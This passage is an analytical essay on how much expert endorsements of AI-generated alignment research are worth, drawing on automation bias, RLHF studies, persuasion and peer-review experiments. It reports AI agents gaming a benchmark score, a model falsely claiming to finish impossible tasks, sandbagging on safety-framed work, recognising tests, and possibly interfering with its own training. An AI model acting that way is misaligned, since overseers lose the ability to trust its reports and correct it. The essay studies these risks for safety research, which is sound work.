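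Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts Dellsén's mathematics but argues that the result depends entirely on his assumption that a more dependent group is no more likely to agree when H is true. Since such a group agrees more often overall, it must then agree more often when H is false, so Dellsén has assumed what he needed to show. If he had instead assumed that the groups were equally likely to agree when H is false, the result would have been reversed.

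The two endorsers from before illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Working independently, they jointly approved 97 results, 81 sound and 16 flawed, so a jointly approved result had an 84% chance of being sound. Suppose they discuss the papers and now jointly approve 104, although each still approves 130 in total. If all seven extra joint approvals go to flawed results, as Dellsén's assumption requires, the chance drops to 78%. If all seven go to sound results, it rises to 85%. Either could happen, since one endorser might talk the other into a mistake or explain why a strange-looking result is right.

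Dellsén told Wright that he meant the comparison to apply only once both groups have agreed. That restriction doesn't seem to help, because the 78% and the 85% are both how confident a reader should be once the pair has agreed.

Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable because of how groups reason. A group that examines a hypothesis from more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error, and autonomous members make better use of the viewpoints the group contains. Having members with different skills and knowledge helps for the same reason. This is a claim about how people catch mistakes, so experiments could in principle show it to be wrong. It is also more plausible because Wright does not claim that it follows from probability theory alone.

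### When the source is an AI system's argument

Dellsén's idea of autonomy works less well for AI-written papers than for human colleagues, because it rules out endorsers who defer to the AI but does little to rule out those persuaded by a bad argument. An endorser who would never take an AI system's word for anything, but who reads its paper closely and finds the reasoning convincing, is fully autonomous in Dellsén's sense, since only the argument had any influence. But if the AI's flawed papers are as convincing to this reader as its sound ones, the endorser is also what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. Wright makes the related point that a human expert can persuade a colleague by explaining her reasoning while the colleague continues to think for himself.

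Lackey's point about double-checking carries over more easily. The formula is the same whether Chad checks Beth's answer or an AI agent's, and a check that would expose half of the mistakes is valuable in both cases. Her other case, in which Chad considers only whether Beth is a good person to copy from, is more doubtful. Barnett notes that if the reader already knows that Chad vetted Beth and found her reliable, the vetting is the evidence and Chad's agreement with any particular answer adds nothing. With an AI system, vetting may also provide less evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra does less on coding tasks with a safety framing, so a good record on other work might not extend to alignment research. Whether experts can vouch for an AI system in general is a separate question, which depends on evidence about its aims as well as its skill.

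Barnett's chicken example also applies to an endorser who asks another copy of the model that wrote a paper to check it, because the two copies may share whatever weakness produced a mistake. They will sometimes disagree, since language models give varying answers, but their disagreements could reflect chance more than the detection of errors. In another of Barnett's examples, a student asks three friends who have worked independently and goes with the majority. She may well be more accurate than any one of them, but someone who has already seen their three answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, an endorser who reads three automated reviews and sides with two of them has provided a useful summary, but no additional evidence for a reader who has the reviews.

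Wright's argument about different viewpoints seems to hold up best. A human endorser has a different viewpoint from the agent's, which improves the chances of catching slips like the telltale file name in the invented deception test. But because of the same difference, the endorser may not think to look for a mistake that no human colleague would make.

### When an argument makes authority irrelevant

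So far the reader has been someone who learns only that an expert approved. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a reader who can follow the argument has little left to learn from its supporters' standing.

Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener sensibly believes the geologist and doubts the boy. Then both present full and equally good technical cases, with references that check out. If the listener knows enough to follow both cases, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears.

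The technical term is screening off. Suppose a sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it runs. Knowing only that it is night, one should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Knowing that the sprinkler is on, one should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks that truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these arguments convince the experts. For a reader who knows the argument, therefore,

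P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

Applied to endorsements, this means that the likelihood ratio of an approval falls to 1 once the reader has fully assessed everything that led to it. That condition is hard to meet, and Yudkowsky says that in practice nobody can do without authority completely. A leading expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Judging an inference may also take intuition built up over thirty years, which an expert cannot pass on to the reader. A reader who cannot follow the argument at all hears only "impressive noises".

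The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the post that full technical cases rarely reach an audience that can understand them, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed but replied that people tend to lean too much on authority even when they can partly judge the arguments. Both seem right about alignment research. A specialist with an hour should read the paper rather than find out who has praised it, but a board member who does the same may come away with little more than an impression of competence.

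Goldman describes how a layperson like the board member, who usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, may still have good reasons to think that the expert's are good. A later discovery can undermine those reasons. Goldman imagines resting in a parked car with his eyes shut while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. He naturally believes the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A board member who discovers that the endorser never opened the code is in much the same situation, at least for any flaw that only the code would reveal.

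How much evidence an endorsement provides therefore depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose, in another invented example, that reading the agent's papers carefully exposes 60 of the 100 flawed results but also leads readers to reject 10 sound ones by mistake. Checking the code exposes 20 of the 40 remaining flawed results. For simplicity, assume that everyone who makes the same check reaches the same verdict, and that neither the endorser nor any reader who has checked the result found a problem.

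| Reader | Probability before the endorsement | After, if the endorser read only the paper | After, if the endorser also checked the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board member who cannot assess either | 50% | 69% | 82% |
| Researcher who has read the paper | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Researcher who has read the paper and checked the code | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The endorser who read only the paper has given the board member useful evidence but has given the two researchers none. This is a simplification, because real people making the same check notice different things, so the researchers would normally learn a little from a second careful reading. It still shows that whether an endorser is independent depends on what they need to be independent of and who is relying on them. An endorser whose only information is the AI's paper can help a board member who was unable to judge it, but to help a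 specialist who has judged it, the endorser needs to have done or known something more.

A person's ability to check a claim can also change over time. Goldman notes that whether a statement is accessible only to experts depends on the time and the point of view. In 2000 it took an astronomer to say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to tell. Likewise, a claim about how a model will behave after release may be far beyond a board member's ability to check before the decision and plain to everybody afterwards. Endorsements matter most before the outcome is plain, which for a dangerous model is also when a mistake can still be avoided.

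### What an endorser can add

The most common view is that an endorser can contribute background knowledge that even an expert reader could not get from the paper. For example, the endorser may know of an earlier result that conflicts with the new one, or of a failed attempt at the same method. The NeurIPS authors who graded the AI agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had this advantage. But AI agents can also search the literature, as the agents in that study did, so an endorser is more likely to add something new from unpublished work, such as an experiment that a team abandoned or a detail of the model's training that makes a certain test unreliable.

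An endorser can also re-derive the conclusion from the same question or data without following the AI's steps, like the second-opinion doctor who sets the earlier diagnosis aside. For the deception test in the invented endorsement chain, a researcher could read the transcripts and decide what they show before opening the agent's 60-page paper. That researcher would be more likely to notice if the agent had misread them. This is hard to do honestly after reading the paper, because someone who knows the expected answer may stop looking as soon as they reach it. Re-deriving the conclusion also doesn't help with a fault in the shared starting point. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the researcher will draw the same wrong conclusion from the transcripts as the agent did.

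Replication provides stronger evidence because it produces new data, but how much stronger depends largely on what the endorser repeats. Running the agent's code again would expose an invented figure, and running it with fresh random seeds might expose a lucky one. But no number of reruns would reveal that the file name had given the test away, since they would all use the same file. Writing new situations and building a separate test takes much more work, but it gives the endorser a real chance of getting a different answer if the original was wrong, so agreement between the two tests is better evidence.

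An endorser may also know how work of this kind usually goes wrong. Even with no new facts about the particular result, they can find more flaws in the same amount of time by looking where flaws are most likely, which lowers the rate of false endorsements. Experience with human research is only a partial guide to where those places are. Wen and colleagues, who had worked on the weak-to-strong problem themselves, predicted none of the ways in which their agents gamed the score. An endorser who has since read about the flipped predictions will know to check the log of submissions, which a reviewer with thirty years' experience of human scientists might never think to request.

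## Can an AI system's persuasiveness pass through the expert who checks it?

An AI system can get flawed research endorsed in two ways. The expert may check less because the work looks finished or because the AI is usually right. Or the expert may check as carefully as ever but still miss mistakes, because developers trained the AI on human approval and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people don't notice. Both raise the false-endorsement rate, and a reader who relies on the endorsement is then relying on how convincing the AI is.

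### When experts check less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice. In the invented deception test, if an AI reviewer reports no problems with the code, the endorser may make an omission error by never opening the folder and so missing the telltale file name. If the agent scores an evasive answer as honest, the endorser makes a commission error by accepting that score.

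*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that automation bias affected experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review also covered complacency, which sets in when people divide their attention between the machine and other tasks, and which practice alone did not overcome. A researcher who has to sign off a dozen AI-written papers on top of their own work is in much the same position.

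*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that concentrates on health care, notes that most research finds better overall performance with decision aids, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors these aids introduce. The evidence on experience is mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on that review, says that people rely less on technology as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but that familiarity with a system can also make them doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

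A more accurate AI can make the problem worse. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation increases automation bias, which makes people less able to catch the remaining failures. Some people miss a failure even after opening the information that would have exposed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". An endorser's statement that they "went through the code" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

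Checking less can be sensible when an agent has a good record. But an endorsement based mainly on that record adds almost nothing for a reader who already knows it, as with the student who copied from a classmate he had vetted.

### When the advice is wrong

The best estimate of how much wrong advice can mislead a trained professional comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

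Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice. These figures don't include a comparison with radiologists who had no advice, so part of each drop may come from the loss of good advice. The AI was also simulated, and it gave a rating rather than an argument.

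*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a larger simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision about ten times as likely. Other research cited there found that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations.

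There is less evidence on language models. They may well make automation bias worse, because fluent, assured prose can make content seem more reliable than it is, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes fairly close to such a test. Physicians answered, saw a language model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse, with an odds ratio of about 46. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

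That odds ratio is less alarming than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It also groups unchanged answers with worse ones, and a physician who ignores a bad suggestion has not been misled. Perhaps more interestingly, physicians tended to rate the biased responses neutrally or negatively. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong but been unable to use this to improve their answers.

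Expertise offered more protection in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of the medical language model AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. This is a success for human checking, but the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it could leave out hallucinations that none of them noticed.

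The cardiologists could check AMIE's claims against scan reports. For example, AMIE wrongly stated that a heart scan showed a particular abnormality, and anyone with the report could see that it was not explicitly mentioned there. An endorser can similarly check an AI-written alignment paper against its logs. But the endorser has no such record for checking whether a deception test predicts behaviour after release, so the cardiologists' success may not carry over to the fuzzy questions on which a safety assessment depends.

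### When training rewards approval

An AI system can also learn to produce work that gets past careful reviewers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a simple example. To tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced, raters have to look up the references, which takes time. If they skip this step, training rewards both answers equally.

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which carries this risk. They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This teaches the model to give correct answers only to the extent that the raters can recognise them.

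*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which predates the weak-to-strong experiment, measured what this does to human checking. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

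The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. RLHF increased their approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the outputs' correctness.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | All judgements that were mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading; ratings of arguments from the same task | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
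| Reading; general preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

On the reading task, tossing a coin would have given evaluators an error rate of about 50%. After RLHF, their error rate was higher than that in one version and barely lower in the other, so their approval was almost worthless as evidence.

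The evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF as before, but the outputs had become harder to judge. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. After RLHF, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote convoluted code, so evaluators had to depend on their tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. In one example, evaluators accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while a clearer program that passed 58.3% often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

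### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that flaws in the training set-up may have caused much of this. They wanted to build on the experiment, but noticed that their reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The training code had been cutting each story down to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86 to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

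Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and it stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the gaming, but when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the gaming did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result is evidently fragile, but the newer model or the added reasoning may have mattered as much as the missing text.

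They re-ran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The programming result has held up better. The training code for that experiment also cut off about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They write that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real people with little time cannot check long documents either. The original paper should have disclosed this instead of presenting the training as standard. Still, the reply has some merit for alignment research. A reward model that has never seen the story is a poor stand-in for ordinary feedback, but a fairly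 good one for a reviewer of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, who can judge how an argument sounds but not whether its conclusion is true.

The critique mainly concerns how often ordinary training would produce a misleading model. It doesn't undo the finding that people who tried just as hard approved many more wrong answers once the model had become misleading, and this finding matters more to an endorser. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, so it is unknown how far the finding applies to an alignment researcher with a week instead of ten minutes.

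### AI systems against expert persuaders

A much larger study with newer models, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests how AI systems persuade. It compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 online participants. The experts were competing with the AI, not checking its work.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points beyond that. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after two four-hour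 coaching sessions in which they could see what it would have said in their place. In a further experiment, which measured behaviour, participants were asked to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no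 correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The study tested persuasion on policy questions rather than technical review. Its participants were laypeople with no duty to check anything, and the conversations lasted about 14 minutes, whereas a reviewer can take a week, run the code and ask a colleague. A policy question also has no correct answer, so changing one's mind about it is not a mistake in the way that approving a broken experiment is. Knowledge helped a little even here, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The persuasive effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, although a reviewer may sign off on the work before the effect fades.

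The persuasive effect of sheer quantity may carry over to reviewers. An agent can easily write a 60-page paper with hundreds of claims, and a reviewer can check only some of them. If the rest add to the reviewer's confidence whether or not they are true, reviewers will trust a longer paper more than their checking justifies. This experiment did not test that on reviewers, but it would be surprising if expertise removed the effect for claims the expert never looks at.

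### Are AI-made errors harder to find?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-generated alignment research will be harder to find than those in human research. They note that current models produce convincing but false proofs and oversell unfinished work, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that today's errors are especially well hidden. They are worried about what will happen as the tasks become harder to verify.

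Optimisation pressure has the most experimental support. Training on human feedback favours errors that people overlook, and Wen and colleagues measured this effect, most convincingly on programming. Human authors also write to please reviewers, so AI systems differ from them in degree. The pressure depends on what training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Chen's agents, which worked on the ten alignment failures, pursued benchmark scores rather than a reviewer's approval, so a flawed benchmark was the greater danger. The argument is strongest for fuzzy research, where approval may be the only available reward.

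The second reason is that AI systems make alien mistakes, which a human reviewer would not think to look for. Besides the file name that gives a test away, Bowkis and colleagues mention that models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test from details that no person would notice. The weak-to-strong experiment is decent evidence that AI errors can surprise experts, since the researchers failed to predict how their agents would game the score. But an unfamiliar error can also be easy to catch. Few human authors invent a reference, and anyone who looks it up will find out. Some AI errors are familiar, too. The reviewers of the two rejected NeurIPS-style papers recognised the agent's main fallacy as one that people also commit. It is still a guess that alien mistakes are harder to catch on average.

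AI research may also be more correlated than human research, because agents share weights, training data and reward models. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues hints at this, since a model from a different company made nearly all the same mistakes on the same question. But one question is weak evidence, and human research is correlated too, because researchers share teachers, methods and fashions. The more original part of the argument is that assessors could miss such links even if they looked for them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider how each one landed and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two lets you work out the third. Similarly, assessors who compared papers only in pairs could wrongly conclude that a whole group was independent. The links can also change suddenly. For example, if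 a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't do so would fail at once.

Volume is the fourth reason. A safety assessment that draws on thousands of papers has more room for hidden connections than one that draws on ten, and reviewers with more to read may hurry. The second half of this fits the older research on complacency, in which competing tasks drew people's attention away from the machine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, show how hurried review and approval-seeking research could reinforce each other. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between a careful assessment and a quick one:

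authors' gain from aiming at acceptance = α + βy

reviewers' gain from assessing quickly = γ + κx

Here y is the share of reviews that are quick and x is the share of authors who aim at acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α and γ are −1 and β and κ are 2. Each gain is then positive only when more than half of the other side has chosen the easy option. If both shares start above half, they rise until everyone takes the easy option, and if both start below half, they fall to zero. AI raises α by reducing the effort needed to write papers aimed at acceptance. If α rose to −0.5, authors would gain from aiming at acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews were quick. Liu and colleagues present a theory about incentives and do not claim to forecast any particular conference, but the theory explains how reviewers could slide into worse checking although none of them wanted that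 outcome.

The last reason is that the best alignment solutions for very advanced AI might rest on concepts or patterns that no human can follow. This argument is only about the future, since the researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment said they could still understand their agents' ideas. Reviewers who know they can't follow an argument can decline to endorse it, which would be frustrating but safe, so the danger comes from arguments they wrongly believe they have followed.

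Bowkis and colleagues add that these problems would compound if agents began to design the measures of success as well as the methods. A flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that optimised for it.

Researchers could test much of this directly by giving the same reviewers AI-written and human-written alignment papers with known errors, hiding who wrote which, and counting the errors they miss. The closest evidence is an audit, cited by Liu and colleagues, of two AI research systems. Its accuracy in detecting problems such as leaked test data was 53.7% from the finished papers alone and 81.5% with the records of how the systems had worked. A polished paper can evidently hide a lot, but the audit included no human-written papers for comparison, so it cannot show that AI-written ones hide more.

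### Do experts become warier?

Experts know that AI systems make mistakes, so they may trust AI-generated research less. If they do, even many unreliable papers would barely change their beliefs about a model's safety. Developers would waste a lot of computing power, but they would not gain the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

Professionals sometimes give too little weight to good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. The physicians with access may have disregarded its good answers or not known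 how to get them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which help from GPT-4 led to a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians are also trained in AI.

Labelling a message as AI-generated may not make people warier of it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. That research concerns persuasion, and alignment researchers are probably more suspicious than the general public because they study how AI systems fail. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed many of the wrong suggestions they were given, even though they believed the suggestions came from an AI.

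The medical studies together suggest that professionals can follow bad advice and neglect good advice, so the problem may be less how much they trust AI than whether they can tell when to trust it. General wariness does not fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an agent's results are sound, and that an endorser approves 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones. An approved result then has a 53% chance of being sound. If the endorser grows suspicious and approves half as many results, sound and flawed alike, the rates fall to 45% and 40%, but the chance is still 53%. If the suspicion instead leads them to rerun experiments and look for hidden faults, so that they approve 45% of sound results but only 10% of flawed ones, the chance rises to 82%.

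## How much does a well-known endorser's name add?

Readers seldom know how often an endorser approves flawed work, so many go by reputation instead. They will probably trust an AI-written paper more if a famous alignment researcher calls it sound than if an unknown reviewer does so after making the same checks. Prestige transfer is the credibility a result gains from the reputation of a person or institution linked to it.

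An endorser's reputation begins with work that other people could check. A researcher publishes experiments, other teams repeat them, and most of the findings hold up. Her colleagues reasonably conclude that she can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one. After some years they no longer remember the experiments, only that she is usually right. She then vouches for an AI agent's conclusion about how a model will behave after release. Neither she nor anyone else can fully check that conclusion, but her readers trust it about as much as they trust her experiments.

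Readers can trust an endorsement too much even if the endorser is honest and has earned her reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the results she sees are sound. When she judges experiments, she approves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones, so an experiment she approves has a 90% chance of being sound. When she judges predictions about released models, she still approves 90% of the sound ones but also 60% of the flawed ones, so a prediction she approves has only a 60% chance of being sound. Readers who assume she judges predictions as well as she judges experiments will overestimate that chance by 30 percentage points.

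### What names do to reviewers

Three experiments on peer review show how much an author's name can change experts' opinions of a paper they have in front of them.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not affect the result. A journal editor sent the paper out for review with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before they saw any name.

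| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had the same data. Highly cited reviewers were no less influenced by the name than others. Huber and colleagues doubt that reviewers were trying to win favour, because the reviews were anonymous. They suspect a halo effect, in which people extend a good impression of what they know about someone to what they don't know.

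This effect is very large, but it comes from one paper, and few endorsers are as eminent as a Nobel laureate. The penalty for being unknown is also less certain than the bonus for being famous. When the invitation already named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version.

In a 2016 experiment on peer review, Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript about communication during surgery, put five subtle errors in it, and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) reports that 62 reviewers saw the names and 57 did not. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of the reviewers who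 saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not.

Both groups found the same number of errors, on average fewer than one of the five. The names apparently made reviewers more lenient but no less observant, though reviewers found so few errors that the number could hardly have fallen. Because the manuscript contained known errors, the two acceptance figures approximate false-endorsement rates, but the errors were minor enough that a reviewer could have noticed some and still wanted the paper published. Okike suggested that reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues.

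The third experiment, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), used 500 real submissions to a computer science conference. The organisers assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see who had written it and two who could not. A famous author, meaning one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall, multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63. An author from a top university multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A famous author would therefore raise a 30% chance of a favourable review to 41%.

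Some of this may be because famous authors write better papers. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using scores from reviewers who saw no names, but the scores of any two such reviewers were only loosely correlated (0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, such a rough measure would miss part of the difference in quality, and the analysis would attribute that part to fame. Reviewers could also say which papers they wanted to review, and half of them could see the authors' names when they did so. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the study's design and methods.

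Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Okike said that his result conflicted with several earlier randomised trials in medicine. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank with 1,498 papers, in which hiding names made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few and can reach incompatible conclusions. We can be fairly confident that names can sway experts, but we don't know how large the effect usually is.

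These experiments all measure how an author's name affects reviewers. Extending their results to how an endorser's name affects readers is an inference. The effect on readers might be larger, because the reviewers had the whole paper and a duty to judge it, while many readers of an endorsement have neither. It might be smaller, because an endorser did not do the research and may have spent only an afternoon looking at it.

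### Is there direct evidence about endorsers?

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI-generated research with and without a famous expert's endorsement, and the closest studies measure something else.

Some studies measure attention. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (2026), senior economists shared the papers of a random half of nearly 600 job candidates on Twitter. According to the trial's registration, *Social Media Exposure and Job Outcomes*, the organisers looked for economists with more than 4,500 followers. The shared papers got 400% more views, and those candidates received one more campus visit on average. This is good evidence that a well-known person can get a paper noticed. It doesn't show that anyone became more confident in the findings, since hiring committees could have read the paper and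 judged it for themselves.

The evidence on citations conflicts. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 8,000 machine-learning papers and found that those shared by influencers had two to three times the median citations of similar papers. But the influencers may have picked papers that would have done well anyway. Cosmos reports an experiment in which scientists with an average of 20,000 followers shared papers over three years. Those papers got more downloads than a control group but no more citations.

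Expert support seems to make claims in the news more believable. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), a survey that included human-written and AI-generated articles, found that expert quotes made articles more credible on every topic it tested. However, the readers were members of the public, and a quoted expert may supply information as well as a name.

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied AI-generated podcasts and study guides in a university course. A named teaching assistant had checked and corrected the materials, which were labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggested that the label gave them a reason to use the materials but did not stop them checking. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a research assistant's notes of brief conversations, and no group received the same materials without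 the label. The teaching assistant was also someone the students knew from tutorials, not a celebrity.

Adding a human to an AI's work does not always help its credibility. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. Participants rated advice labeled "human + AI" as less reliable than advice labeled as coming from a human physician. SciComm Bites describes a similar result for health arguments, where people rated a collaboration between experts and AI about as low as AI alone. But these labels describe joint work by unnamed people, not an expert staking a reputation on having checked the AI's work.

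### When a reputation is good evidence

There is a reasonable case for giving weight to a famous endorser's name. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* cites the sociologist Robert Merton's point that an eminent scientist's standing reflects many past judgements of their work. Readers who don't have time to review that work can use the scientist's reputation as a quick summary of it. Famous endorsers also have more to lose if they vouch for something wrong, which gives them a reason to check properly.

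*The cases for and against double-blind reviews* suggests a test of this argument. If well-known authors owed their success only to good work, reviewers would accept their papers just as often with the names removed. Reviewers accepted Smith's paper far less often without his name. But the test is too strict, because a reviewer who cannot settle whether a paper is right may sensibly give some weight to the author's record. Smith's name changed the verdicts, but we would need to know how often his papers turn out to be right to judge whether it changed them too much. Because the name affected the verdicts, a reader who knows the author is famous and then hears that reviewers liked the paper may be counting the author's fame twice.

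An endorser's reputation is good evidence that an endorsement is reliable only if the endorser earned it by making the same kind of judgement. Mistakes must also come to light, and people must blame the endorser for them. Alignment research only partly meets these conditions.

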